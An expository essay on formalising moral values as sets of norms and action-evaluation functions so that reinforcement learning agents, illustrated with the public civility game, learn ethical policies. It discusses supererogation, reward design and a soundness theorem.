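# Formalising moral values as norms and action-evaluation functions for learning agents

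## Moral values, norms and learning agents: the background

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically. One of its formalisms represents a moral value, such as civility or safety, as a set of norms that serve the value and a function that scores each action by how far it promotes or demotes the value. The formalism addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so an ethical standard affects what it learns only if the reward reflects that standard. Designers who want the agent to learn the standard therefore have to express it in a form that can be included in the reward.

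The formalism comes from a group of researchers in Barcelona. Their 2020 paper, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar), illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room. A robot can learn correctly and still do this if its designer rewards speed and forgets the vase. The most common remedy in this field is to change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), lists 22 works that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy, the next largest group.

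### One agent, one reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. A Markov decision process describes how the two interact. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor, written γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

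Suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel to the pharmacy. At the start it can wait, go through a ward, or try a side door. The way through the ward takes two steps and always works. The side door leads straight into the pharmacy in one step, but it is open only one time in four. Otherwise the robot finds itself in front of a locked door and has to go through the ward after all, which makes three steps. The robot receives 20 for the step that brings it to the pharmacy and −1 for every other step, and γ is 0.7. (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the same three numbers in their own example, the public civility game.)

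A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each of them collects, multiplying the second reward by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Going through the ward yields −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The side door yields 20 if it is open and −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1 if it is locked, so its average, called the expected return, is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8.1, or about 11.1. Waiting for ever has an expected return of about −3.3. A policy with the highest expected return is called optimal, and here that is going through the ward. If γ were below one third, the side door would be better, because a one-in-four chance of an immediate 20 would then matter more than the certainty of 20 one step later.

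These sums require knowing how often the door is open. A learning agent usually does not know such things and has to find out by acting. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms for this, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry is a running estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, the algorithm corrects the entry:

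Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how large each correction is. Let α be 0.5 and let all entries start at zero. On its first trip through the ward, the robot changes the entry for "start, go through the ward" to 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and the entry for "ward, go on to the pharmacy" to 0.5 × 20 = 10. On the second trip, the reward for reaching the pharmacy begins to affect the first entry, which becomes −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.5) = 2.75. On the third trip this entry reaches 6.125, and it keeps rising towards 13. The entry for the side door fluctuates because what happens at the door varies by chance, and it settles near 11.1 only if α shrinks over time. The robot must also keep trying actions that look inferior, or it might never discover that they are not. A common method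 is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally.

Q-learning provably finds an optimal policy given enough trials under these conditions. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the formalism, uses only algorithms that work with tables. Neural networks can replace the table when there are too many states to list, as in chess, but then the guarantee is lost. The guarantee matters because a designer who shapes the reward to make the optimal policy ethical gains little if the agent never finds that policy.

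### Several rewards at once

Now suppose the patients in the ward are asleep and the robot wakes them whenever it enters. The reward above does not account for this. One could subtract a penalty from it, but it is unclear how large the penalty should be. The alternative is to keep a second, separate reward, for example −1 each time the robot enters the ward and 0 otherwise.

This turns the problem into a multi-objective Markov decision process. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this as an ordinary Markov decision process except that the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. Each policy then has one expected return per objective.

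| Policy at the start | Expected return, delivery | Expected return, quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the ward | 13 | −1 |
| Try the side door | 11.1 | −0.5 |
| Wait for ever | −3.3 | 0 |

No policy in the table beats another on both counts, so there is no longer a single best one. Researchers call such a collection of unbeaten policies a Pareto set. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses vector rewards to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. Someone still has to make the trade-off, usually with a scalarisation function, which turns each policy's list of returns into one number and so ranks the policies.

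The Barcelona group's list has two entries. The individual reward measures how well the agent does its own task, without ethical considerations. The ethical reward measures how well its actions accord with a moral value. The last row of the table shows why the agent needs both, since a robot judged only on quiet would do best by never delivering anything.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

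The −1 for waking patients was made up. The formalism is meant to replace such guesses with something a designer can state and defend, and it begins with norms.

A norm is a rule that attaches one of three deontic operators to an action: obligation, permission or prohibition. It may also have a precondition, the facts that must hold for the norm to apply. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a permission to kick garbage out of the way if it lies in front of the agent, an obligation to clean up garbage that lies in front, and an obligation to clean up any garbage the agent can see. The two obligations differ only in their preconditions, but the second requires much more work.

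An agent violates a prohibition by performing the prohibited action and an obligation by not performing the required one. It cannot violate a permission. Serramia and colleagues tie these three operators to moral judgements about the action. Obligation suits an action that is good to perform and bad to skip, permission suits one that is good to perform, and prohibition suits one that is bad to perform and good to skip. A norm can therefore promote or demote a value. For example, if cleaning is good from the standpoint of civility, a norm that obliges or permits cleaning promotes civility, and a norm that prohibits it demotes civility.

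There are two ways to make a machine follow a norm. The first, called regimentation, is to remove the forbidden action so that the agent cannot choose it. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, object that such an agent cannot adapt when an unforeseen situation calls for breaking the rule. They also report the view that a rule nobody can break is closer to a rule of a game than to a norm. The second way is to leave the action available and attach a penalty to it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this, which fits reinforcement learning well because a penalty is just a negative reward.

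### Where promotion and demotion come from

The word "value" has unrelated meanings in reinforcement learning and ethics. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state. For example, the value of the robot's starting state is 13 if it goes through the ward. In ethics, a value is a standard such as civility, fairness or safety. It is clearer to call the number "expected return" and keep "value" for the ethical standard.

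The idea that actions promote or demote values is older than its use in rewards. It comes from research on argumentation, above all that of Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson at the University of Liverpool. Their overview of the subject, *Value-based Argumentation*, traces it to two philosophical sources. Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience. John Searle observed that perfectly rational people with perfect information can still disagree about what to do, because they hold different values. Bench-Capon therefore proposed a model in which each argument is linked to a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience prefers the value behind the argument to the value behind the attack. For example, if Sarah buys a new car, she cannot afford a holiday, but this is no objection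 to the holiday for someone who, like her, would rather travel.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, connected this to a formal model of agents' actions. They start from a pattern for justifying an action: in the present circumstances, the action will lead to new circumstances, which will realise a goal, which will promote a value. In the hospital, one might argue that the robot should try the side door because it may then reach the pharmacy without waking the patients, which promotes rest. The pattern comes with sixteen critical questions, one of which is whether the action has a side effect that demotes some other value. Here the obvious candidate would be promptness. To make the pattern precise, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a function that labels each transition between states, for each value, with a plus (promoted),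 a minus (demoted) or an equals sign (neutral).

This is already close to what a designer of rewards needs, but it has two limitations. First, a sign can support an argument for or against an action, but it has no magnitude, and a learning agent needs numbers because it adds up rewards over many steps. Second, the notion of a value is very broad. Atkinson and Bench-Capon let it cover aspirations, interests and even tastes, whereas Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, insist that a moral value is more than a preference and concerns what is good or bad from an ethical point of view.

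Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, linked the two lines of work. They adapted Bench-Capon's definitions to choosing norms for a society, and took a norm to be related to a value when the norm's goal promotes or demotes that value. Rodríguez Soto's thesis adapts their account to reinforcement learning. How norms and values ought to fit together over time is still an open question. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, point out that even a good fit does not last, because people join and leave a society and its values and norms both change.

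### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced the public civility game in 2020 and have used it as their main example since. Every day, two agents, Left and Right, cross a small grid from their starting points to their destinations. A piece of garbage lies in their way, in one of six cells. At each tick, an agent either moves (forward, left or right) or, if the garbage is directly in front of it, pushes the garbage in one of those directions. The two agents cannot occupy the same cell. A state consists of the positions of Left, Right and the garbage. A day lasts at most 20 ticks, and an agent with nothing in its way needs three to arrive.

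The individual reward gives an agent 20 at its destination and −1 anywhere else, which encourages it to hurry. An agent hit by garbage loses a further 3, but the agent that threw it loses nothing. The individual reward therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid hitting its neighbour, just as the hospital robot's first reward gave the robot no reason to let the patients sleep.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used a simpler version of the game in their 2022 paper, in which only Left learns. The garbage blocks Left's path. Right walks towards its destination, except that at the beginning it has a 50% chance of standing still. The individual reward is again 20 at the destination and −1 elsewhere.

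An agent that finds the garbage in front of it can follow one of three policies. Under the unethical policy, it pushes the garbage away at once to arrive as fast as possible, even if the garbage hits the other agent. Under the regimented policy, it waits until the other agent is no longer nearby and then pushes the garbage aside. This obeys the norm against throwing garbage at others but does nothing more for civility. (The name "regimented" is a little misleading, because the agent can still break the norm.) Under the ethical policy, it takes the garbage to the nearest bin, which is slower but keeps the street clean.

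Rodríguez Soto calls the game a toy but holds that it contains all the problems an agent faces in ethical decision-making. That claim is generous, because the game has a single moral value and nobody disputes which of the three policies is the civil one. Vishwanath and colleagues found the game only in papers by this one team, in a field where teams rarely test their methods on the same problems. The game still illustrates the formalism well, because it is small enough to calculate every return exactly.

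The first step of the approach, reward specification, defines an ethical reward for civility alongside the agent's individual reward. The second, ethical embedding, combines the two into a single reward whose best policies are ethical, so an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can learn an ethical policy.

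## The definition: a set of norms and a scoring function

Reward specification has to start from a definition of the moral value. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published a detailed definition in 2020 and a shorter one in 2022. The two definitions differ mainly in how they account for the situation in which an agent acts.

### The 2020 definition

In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defined a norm as a triple:

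n = ⟨c, θ(a), p⟩

The precondition c is a set of predicates (statements that can be true or false of a situation), θ is a deontic operator (Obl for obligation, Per for permission, Prh for prohibition) that applies to the action a, and p is a positive number, the penalty for breaking the norm. Other researchers had already defined norms by a precondition and an operator, and the 2020 paper added the penalty. A permission also has a penalty, but it never takes effect.

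The norm against throwing garbage at people looks like this:

n₁ = ⟨{adj_agent, front_garbage}, Prh(throw_to_agent), p₁⟩

If the agent has garbage in front of it and another agent next to it, it must not throw the garbage at the other agent, and it receives a penalty of p₁ if it does.

The "signature" of a moral value is the pair ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms that promote the value. E is the action-evaluation function: E(c, a) is a real number for the action a under the precondition c. A positive number means that the action is praiseworthy, a negative one that it is blameworthy, and zero that it is neutral. The signature of civility is ⟨{n₁}, E⟩, where

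- E({front_garbage}, garbage_to_wastebasket) = eval, a positive number
- E({adj_agent, front_garbage}, throw_to_agent) < 0
- E(c, a) = 0 in all other cases

In their experiments, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both p₁ and eval to 10.

Read literally, the last line gives the agent credit for binning garbage only when nobody is near. If there is garbage in front of the agent and a neighbour next to it, the full set of true predicates is {adj_agent, front_garbage}, and no line gives binning a positive score for that set. In the experiments, however, the agent receives its 10 for any push that puts the garbage into a bin, so a precondition must mean "at least these facts hold". This reading does not determine which score counts when two preconditions hold at once and give the same action different scores. Civility has so few scores that this conflict never occurs.

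### The 2022 definition

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues simplified both parts in 2022. They dropped preconditions and penalties, so a norm is just θ(a), an operator on an action. E assigns each action a number from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it).

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ⟨c, θ(a), p⟩ | θ(a) |
| Score | E(c, a), any real number | E(a), from −1 to 1 |
| Civility norm | n₁, as above | Prh(hit) |
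| Civility scores | positive for binning, negative for throwing at an agent | E(bin) = 1, E(hit) = −1 |

This is surprising because the same paper argues that one cannot judge an action without its context. Its example is performing an abortion with the woman's consent. In many Western European countries people do not consider this blameworthy, but in many other countries they consider it very blameworthy, and morality and law may prohibit it. E takes only the action as input, so it cannot score the same action differently in different contexts.

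The context has moved to two other places, the names of the actions and the list of actions available in each state. "Hit" means throwing garbage so that it hits the other agent, and "bin" means throwing garbage into a bin. Both names include the precondition that the agent has run into the garbage. A norm or score counts only in states where the agent can perform the action, and an agent with no garbage in front of it cannot perform "hit".

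In the public civility game, the same push to the left may injure a neighbour in one state, fill a bin in another and only clear the path in a third. To apply the 2022 definition, a designer has to split the push into several actions. In principle this loses no expressive power, because the designer can always replace "a under precondition c" with a new action "a-when-c" that is available only where c holds. But ten independent preconditions could require up to 1,024 versions of a single action. Splitting actions also makes it harder to see what the moral value requires. The obligation to clean up garbage in front and the obligation to clean up any garbage in sight are easy to compare when they are norms about one action with different preconditions. Splitting turns them into norms about two different actions, and a reader has to study the environment to find out how those actions are related.

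Naming an action after its result causes a further problem. Right's first move in the 2022 game is random, so Left may not know whether a push will hit Right. Left chooses to push, but whether the push is a "hit" depends partly on what Right does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's plus and minus signs avoid this problem because they belong to transitions between states, and a transition includes the result.

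Without individual penalties, every breach scores −1. A hospital robot whose norms prohibit both waking patients and running them over would receive the same penalty for either. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call behaviour ethical if it complies with all the norms and is as praiseworthy as possible, so a single breach rules out a policy whatever the penalty. But the relative size of the penalties matters when the agent cannot avoid breaking at least one norm.

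### Why norms and scores

The case for having two components comes from a debate about supererogatory actions, which are good to do but not obligatory. J. O. Urmson began the modern debate in 1958 with his article "Saints and Heroes". Moral philosophers usually sorted actions into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited, and Urmson asked how to classify the act of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Pybus, in *Saints and Heroes* (1982), sums up his answer. The act was not a duty, because we could not tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same. It was clearly not wrong either. But it is inadequate to call it permitted, like taking a walk, because the soldier deserves praise.

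Roderick Chisholm turned this into a general scheme in 1963 that evaluates performing an action separately from omitting it. David Heyd describes the scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). The last column of the table adds how a signature can represent each kind of action.

| Kind of action | To do | Not to do | In a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | good | bad | Obl, score of at least 0 |
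| Neutral | not good | not bad | no duty or prohibition, score 0 |
| Prohibited | bad | good | Prh, score below 0 |
| Supererogatory | good | not bad | no duty, score above 0 |
| Offence | bad | not good | no prohibition, score below 0 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow Heyd in distinguishing two sides of morality. The deontic side consists of duties and prohibitions. These set minimal conditions that a society can expect everyone to meet, with clear criteria for whether someone has met them. The axiological, or evaluative, side consists of ideals, which are open-ended, since one can always be kinder. Others can recommend an ideal but not strictly require it. In the definition, the norms are the minimum, and the scores measure how far an action goes towards the ideal.

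The table also suggests a more technical reason. Chisholm needs two judgements for each action, one on performing it and one on not performing it. E supplies only the first, and the operator supplies the second. Suppose that returning a lost wallet and binning a stranger's garbage both score 0.8. We can't tell from the scores alone that keeping the wallet is wrong and walking past the garbage is not, but we can if there is an obligation to return the wallet.

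The 2020 experiments show what the scores add to a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained two Q-learning agents 300 times in each of three versions of the game: one with only the individual reward, one that added the norm n₁, and one that added both n₁ and the score for binning.

| Reward | Days on which an agent is hurt | Garbage ends up in a bin | Ticks to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 63% | 13% | 3.68 |
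| With the norm | 0% | 45% | 4.05 |
| With the norm and the score | 0% | 100% | 4.08 |

The norm alone stops the violence. It also raises the share of garbage that ends up in a bin, but only because agents forbidden to hit each other push the garbage off the path, and a bin is as convenient as any other spot. When the score is added, they always choose the bin, which takes hardly any more time. The experiment did not test the score alone, so it does not show whether the agents would have stopped hurting each other without the norm.

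### Which scores fit which norms

A designer could write a signature that makes no sense, for example one that prohibits an action and praises it. A consistency constraint is meant to prevent this. In the 2020 version, for every norm ⟨c, θ(a), p⟩ in N:

- if θ is Prh, then E(c, a) < 0
- if θ is Per or Obl, then E(c, a) ≥ 0

The 2020 paper calls the prohibited action "throw_to_agent" in the norm and "throw_garbage" in the scoring function. The two names must refer to the same action, because otherwise the prohibited action would score zero and civility would violate the constraint.

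An obligatory action may score zero, which fits duties that nobody gets credit for, such as not stealing. In the 2020 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues go further and write that actions required by norms are not praiseworthy at all, because they are the minimum expected of everybody. McNamara, in *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, gives a good counterexample of a soldier on guard who holds her position during an attack, at great risk to her life. She does her duty and deserves high praise for it. The formal definition handles this case better than the paper's commentary does, because it allows an obligatory action any score from zero upwards.

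The 2022 version keeps the conditions for prohibited and obligatory actions but drops the one for permitted actions, so a value may now include an explicit permission for a bad action, meaning one with a negative score. The change is smaller than it looks because the 2020 constraint applied only to actions that some norm mentions. An action that no norm mentions could already have a negative score.

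Philosophers disagree about whether such actions exist. In a passage reprinted at the start of *Offence and Virtue Ethics* (2020), Chisholm argues from symmetry that if there is "non-obligatory well-doing", there is plausibly also "permissive ill-doing", and he calls acts of this second kind offences. Heyd is sceptical because the convincing examples are trivial, such as lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, and because it is hard to think of an act that is villainous and yet permitted, since prohibitions exist to prevent such acts. McNamara defends the category with the case of Jack, who does Jill a favour without requiring anything in return. Later, Jill could return the favour without any sacrifice. She is not obliged to, but she would deserve blame if she refused.

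Civility seems to consist largely of small matters like these, so it makes sense that the formalism can represent offences. Pushing the garbage aside and leaving it there would be a natural example, but it scores zero in the public civility game, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe it simply as permitted. A negative score would not change what the agent learns, because their ethical reward ignores negative scores.

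Even when the constraint is met, there may be no ethical policy. Suppose an agent can either give way to a neighbour, which civility obliges it to do and which scores 0, or bin garbage, which scores 1. If it gives way first and bins the garbage at the next step, its discounted score is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If it bins the garbage first, it scores 1 but breaks a norm. An ethical policy must break no norm and also collect as much evaluative reward as any policy, including those that break norms. Neither option does both, so there is no ethical policy, even though the signature is consistent and the right thing to do is obvious. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that an ethical policy exists, citing the principle that "ought" implies "can". A better definition would require only the highest score among policies that break no norm, so the agent would give way first.

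### Could a threshold replace the norms?

If the norms set the minimum and the scores measure how far an action rises above it, the scores alone might be enough. An agent would be permitted to do anything that scores at least zero, and an action would be obligatory if every alternative scored below zero. This rule works in the public civility game, where hitting someone scores −1 and is forbidden, pushing the garbage aside scores 0 and is permitted, and putting it in the bin scores 1 and goes beyond duty. The game therefore provides no evidence that a moral value needs norms.

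Philosophers have discussed a similar proposal as a way of making utilitarianism less demanding. Michael Slote suggested that an action is permissible if its outcome is either the best possible or good enough. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, objects that how good an outcome is differs from how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold may allow people to refuse to do an enormous amount of good even when it would require almost no sacrifice, while a high one sometimes requires great sacrifices for an outcome barely better than an easier one. Slote's threshold applies to overall outcomes, not single values, but the objection carries over. It may well be a duty to bin one's garbage when the bin is two steps away but not when it is at the other end of town. A threshold could reflect this only if the long walk scored lower, although it is, if anything, more praiseworthy. A norm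 with a precondition can instead specify how close the bin has to be for the duty to apply.

Chisholm rejected the order that several thresholds might give, with prohibited actions at the bottom, then offences, then duties, and supererogatory actions at the top. "We cannot say that the supererogatory must be better than the obligatory", he wrote in a passage that appears in *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne* (1994), a Polish article on evaluative and deontic concepts. For example, a soldier's duty to hold her position is a far greater good than an optional small favour.

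The most troublesome case for any threshold comes from Joe Horton. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, since nobody has to give up their arms. It seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without losing anything more. Yet saving one child is surely better than saving none. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, accepts all of this for a similar case and concludes that a wrong act can be morally better than a permissible one. Ranked from worst to best, the three options are then permissible, wrong and permissible, and no threshold can produce that order. Weber, following earlier writers, calls such gaps supererogation holes.

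Norms can produce this pattern of verdicts, but awkwardly. Because a prohibited action must have a negative score, saving one child might get −0.2. Saving none must then get a lower score, say −0.5, and saving both might get 1. Only the middle option is prohibited. The 2022 constraint allows this because it lets permitted actions have negative scores, whereas the 2020 constraint would rule out an explicit permission to do nothing. However, someone who gives up their arms to rescue only one child gets a negative score and so is judged "blameworthy". Not everyone accepts the pattern itself. Horton's own solution is that anyone willing to give up their arms for one child is obliged to save both, so doing nothing is not permissible for that person.

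A learning agent poses a further problem because its scores add up over time. If only its total had to meet a threshold, it could hit a neighbour for −1, bin two pieces of garbage for +2 and still have a positive total. Heyd holds that good deeds beyond duty do not simply cancel violations of duty, and most people would agree. Applying the threshold to each action separately would stop later good deeds from making up for a violation, but it would amount to prohibiting certain actions.

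McNamara arrives at a structure much like a signature by analysing ordinary moral language. He starts from the set of courses of action that are acceptable for a person and ranks them by how much good they do. Whatever all the acceptable courses have in common is obligatory, regardless of the ranking. The ranking determines what goes beyond duty. Suppose you must give someone troubling news. You could send a careful email, which is the least you can do, or telephone, which is better, or visit, which is best. Giving the news is obligatory, and telephoning or visiting goes beyond duty.

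This example also shows that the signature lacks a concept of the least one can do. If all three ways of giving the news have positive scores and none is obligatory in itself, the email counts as supererogatory, just like the visit. McNamara defines an action as beyond duty only if it is permissible and doing the minimum excludes it. An agent following an ethical policy always aims for the highest score, so the omission does not affect what it does, but it would matter to anyone using a signature to judge how much credit an agent deserves.

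### What a signature leaves out

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose the word "signature" to make clear that they wanted a workable model from which agents could learn, not one that captured all the complexity of moral values. In 2022 they dropped the word and called the pair itself a moral value, which makes the definition sound more ambitious than it is.

The definition leaves out motives, among other things. McNamara imagines a man who rescues a baby from a burning building only because he believes that plans for blowing up a school bus are hidden in its nappy. The man does more good than he has to, but he deserves no praise. E would give his rescue the same high score as any other, so it measures how good an action is, although the 2020 definition says it measures how praiseworthy the action is. This matters little for a cleaning robot, because the neighbours care about where the garbage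 goes.

The definition also omits states of affairs, which Heyd considers the main subject of ideals, along with people's characters. One would expect the ideal of civility to be a clean street, but the signature rewards the act of putting garbage into a bin. The agent therefore gains nothing if someone else has already cleaned the street, while an agent that could take garbage out of a bin and put it back would earn the score each time.

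The most serious omission is that the formalism leaves no good deeds optional. It distinguishes them from duties but requires both. The regimented policy in the public civility game, for example, breaks no norm but does not count as ethical. According to Heyd, part of the value of a supererogatory act lies in the agent's freedom not to perform it. The formalism comes close to what he calls the "good-ought tie-up", the view that whatever is good ought to be done, which leaves no room for supererogation.

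Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that their notion of ethical behaviour seems too restrictive. They defend it as necessary for proving that an agent will learn to behave ethically, and compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational players always maximise their utility. A better defence draws on John Rawls, who thought that supererogatory acts would normally be duties if they did not involve loss or risk for the person who performs them. A robot that carries garbage to a bin sacrifices nothing, so on this view it has no claim to be exempt from doing so, though its owner, who has to wait longer for the robot, might have one.

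### Conflicting norms within one value

The 2022 definition assumes that a moral value contains no contradictory norms. Conflicts between norms of different values require a ranking of the values. The consistency constraint rules out the most obvious contradiction within a value, which is obliging and prohibiting the same action, because the action's score would have to be both negative and not negative. In the 2020 version, the constraint rules this out only if the two norms also have the same preconditions. For example, a norm that obliges an action when it rains and another that prohibits it at night satisfy the constraint but still conflict on a rainy night.

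Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that a value with contradictory norms would contain a genuine moral dilemma, one with no solution. They set such dilemmas aside with an argument they attribute to the AI researcher Stuart Russell: a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly cannot do more harm than a human would. McNamara likewise assumes that a person's all-things-considered obligations never conflict, and notes that most discussions of supererogation do the same.

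The argument is a reasonable justification for not worrying about tragic choices, but the assumption also excludes ordinary conflicts. An agent takes one action at a time, so any two obligations that call for different actions at the same moment contradict each other. A robot that must give way to pedestrians and must also pick up litter faces a contradiction whenever it meets a pedestrian and a piece of litter together. A person would let the pedestrian pass and then pick up the litter. Nobody would call this a dilemma, and there are not good arguments for every option. A designer can avoid the contradiction by requiring the robot to pick up litter only when nobody wants to pass, but has to foresee every such coincidence.

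If an agent cannot avoid breaking a norm, it still matters which one it breaks. A contrary-to-duty imperative is an instruction for someone who is not going to do what they ought to do. In Pummer's example, you ought not to murder anyone, but if you are going to, you ought to do it gently. The 2020 definition can express this by attaching a larger penalty to the brutal murder. The 2022 definition gives the same penalty, −1, for violating a prohibition of gentle murder as for violating a prohibition of brutal murder.

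## Turning norms and scores into a reward

A signature describes what a moral value requires, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward for each action in each state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define the ethical reward specification problem as finding a reward whose optimal policies accord with a given moral value. They solve it by turning norms into penalties and positive scores into bonuses, then adding them up.

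### From states to rewards

A norm's precondition is a set of facts, but a Markov decision process contains only states. In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues connected the two with a condition function C, which lists the predicates that are true in each state. If the agent Left has garbage in front of it and the agent Right next to it, C(s) contains both front_garbage and adj_agent, so the norm against throwing garbage at people applies. The 2022 version needs no such function, because a norm about an action k applies in every state s whose set of available actions, A(s), includes k.

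A penalty function then checks whether the agent's actual action a breaks the norm n. In the 2022 version, it has three cases:

- Pₙ(s, a) = −1 if n prohibits k, k is in A(s), and a = k
- Pₙ(s, a) = −1 if n obliges the agent to do k, k is in A(s), and a ≠ k
- Pₙ(s, a) = 0 otherwise

The sum of the penalties over all norms is the normative reward, R_N. The evaluative reward, R_E, comes from the action-evaluation function, with negative scores replaced by zero. Together they make up the ethical reward of the value v:

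R_N(s, a) = Σ Pₙ(s, a)

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

R_v(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a)

The 2020 version works in the same way, except that a breach costs the norm's own penalty p and the score depends on the facts in C(s) as well as on the action. For civility, the two versions give these rewards:

| Action | E (2022) | R_N | R_E | R_v (2022) | R_v (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
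| Push it aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in a bin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A policy's return over a whole day also depends on when the rewards arrive. In the 2022 game, with γ = 0.7, the unethical policy has an expected ethical return of −0.5, which is consistent with a push at the first step that hits Right half the time. The ethical policy has 0.24, which is 0.7⁴, the discounted value of a reward of 1 that arrives at the fifth step. The regimented policy has 0.12, as would happen if the garbage ended up in the bin on half of the days, although the agent is only trying not to hit anyone.

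### What the reward leaves out

Because of the max in R_E, negative scores don't affect the reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further by penalising actions that are bad but permitted. It also means a designer only has to score the praiseworthy actions. But a permitted offence that scores −0.9 then gets the same reward as a neutral action such as taking a walk. In Horton's rescue case, the rewards reverse the order of two of the scores. Saving one child scores −0.2 and saving none scores −0.5, but saving one is prohibited and saving none isn't, so saving one gets a reward of −1 and saving none gets 0.

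The 2022 version loses the gravity of a violation in the same way. Every violation carries a penalty of 1, even if the designer gives graver acts lower scores, because R_E discards those scores. Using E(a) as the penalty for a prohibited action would keep the difference. This would not work for obligations, because E scores actions that are performed, and an agent violates an obligation by failing to act. The separate penalties in the 2020 version cover both prohibitions and obligations.

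Permissions have no effect on the reward, so a permission cannot create an exception to a prohibition. If a robot must stay out of the ward at night but may enter in an emergency, the designer has to write the exception into the precondition of the prohibition, because adding a norm that permits entry in emergencies would leave the penalty in place.

Obligations cause more trouble, because the agent is penalised at every step where it could do its duty but does something else. If two obligations require different actions in the same state, the agent receives −1 for fulfilling one of them and −2 for fulfilling neither. Suppose a robot must both give way to pedestrians and pick up litter. If giving way scores 0, as an ordinary duty might, and picking up litter scores 0.5, the rewards are −1 and −0.5, so the robot picks up the litter and makes the pedestrian wait. The agent can also easily escape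 an obligation, since it applies only where the agent can perform the action. A hospital robot that must help any fallen patient beside it breaks no norm if it takes routes where it never meets one.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add R_N and R_E without weights because, following several moral philosophers, they regard the two sides of morality as equally important. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give a reason to doubt that the two belong on one scale. Goodness comes in degrees, but an action is either right or wrong. A reward also comes in degrees, so it can express how good or bad an action is in some respect, but not that the action is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that reasons for acting differ in kind, and that we should not expect them to be numbers that can always be added up. In R_v, a violation counts as an amount of badness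 that enough praise can offset.

### The soundness theorem

For Knoks and Slavkovik, it makes more sense to apply "right" and "wrong" to whole policies, and to actions as parts of them. The definition of an ethical policy does apply an all-or-nothing test of this kind. Let V_N and V_E be the expected returns of a policy if one counts only R_N or only R_E. The policy is ethical if

V_N = 0 and V_E = M,

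where M is the highest V_E that any policy can reach. In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each half its own name: a policy that satisfies the first equation is norm-compliant, and one that satisfies the second is praiseworthy. They required both to hold from every state, including states that a well-behaved agent would never enter. A single state with two incompatible obligations is then enough to rule out an ethical policy.

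By the soundness theorem of 2022, if an environment has at least one ethical policy, every policy that is optimal for R_v is ethical. The proof first bounds the value of any policy. Penalties are never positive, so V_N ≤ 0, and V_E ≤ M by the definition of M. The sum V_N + V_E therefore cannot exceed M. An ethical policy reaches M, so an optimal policy must reach it too. It can do so only if V_N = 0 and V_E = M, which makes it ethical.

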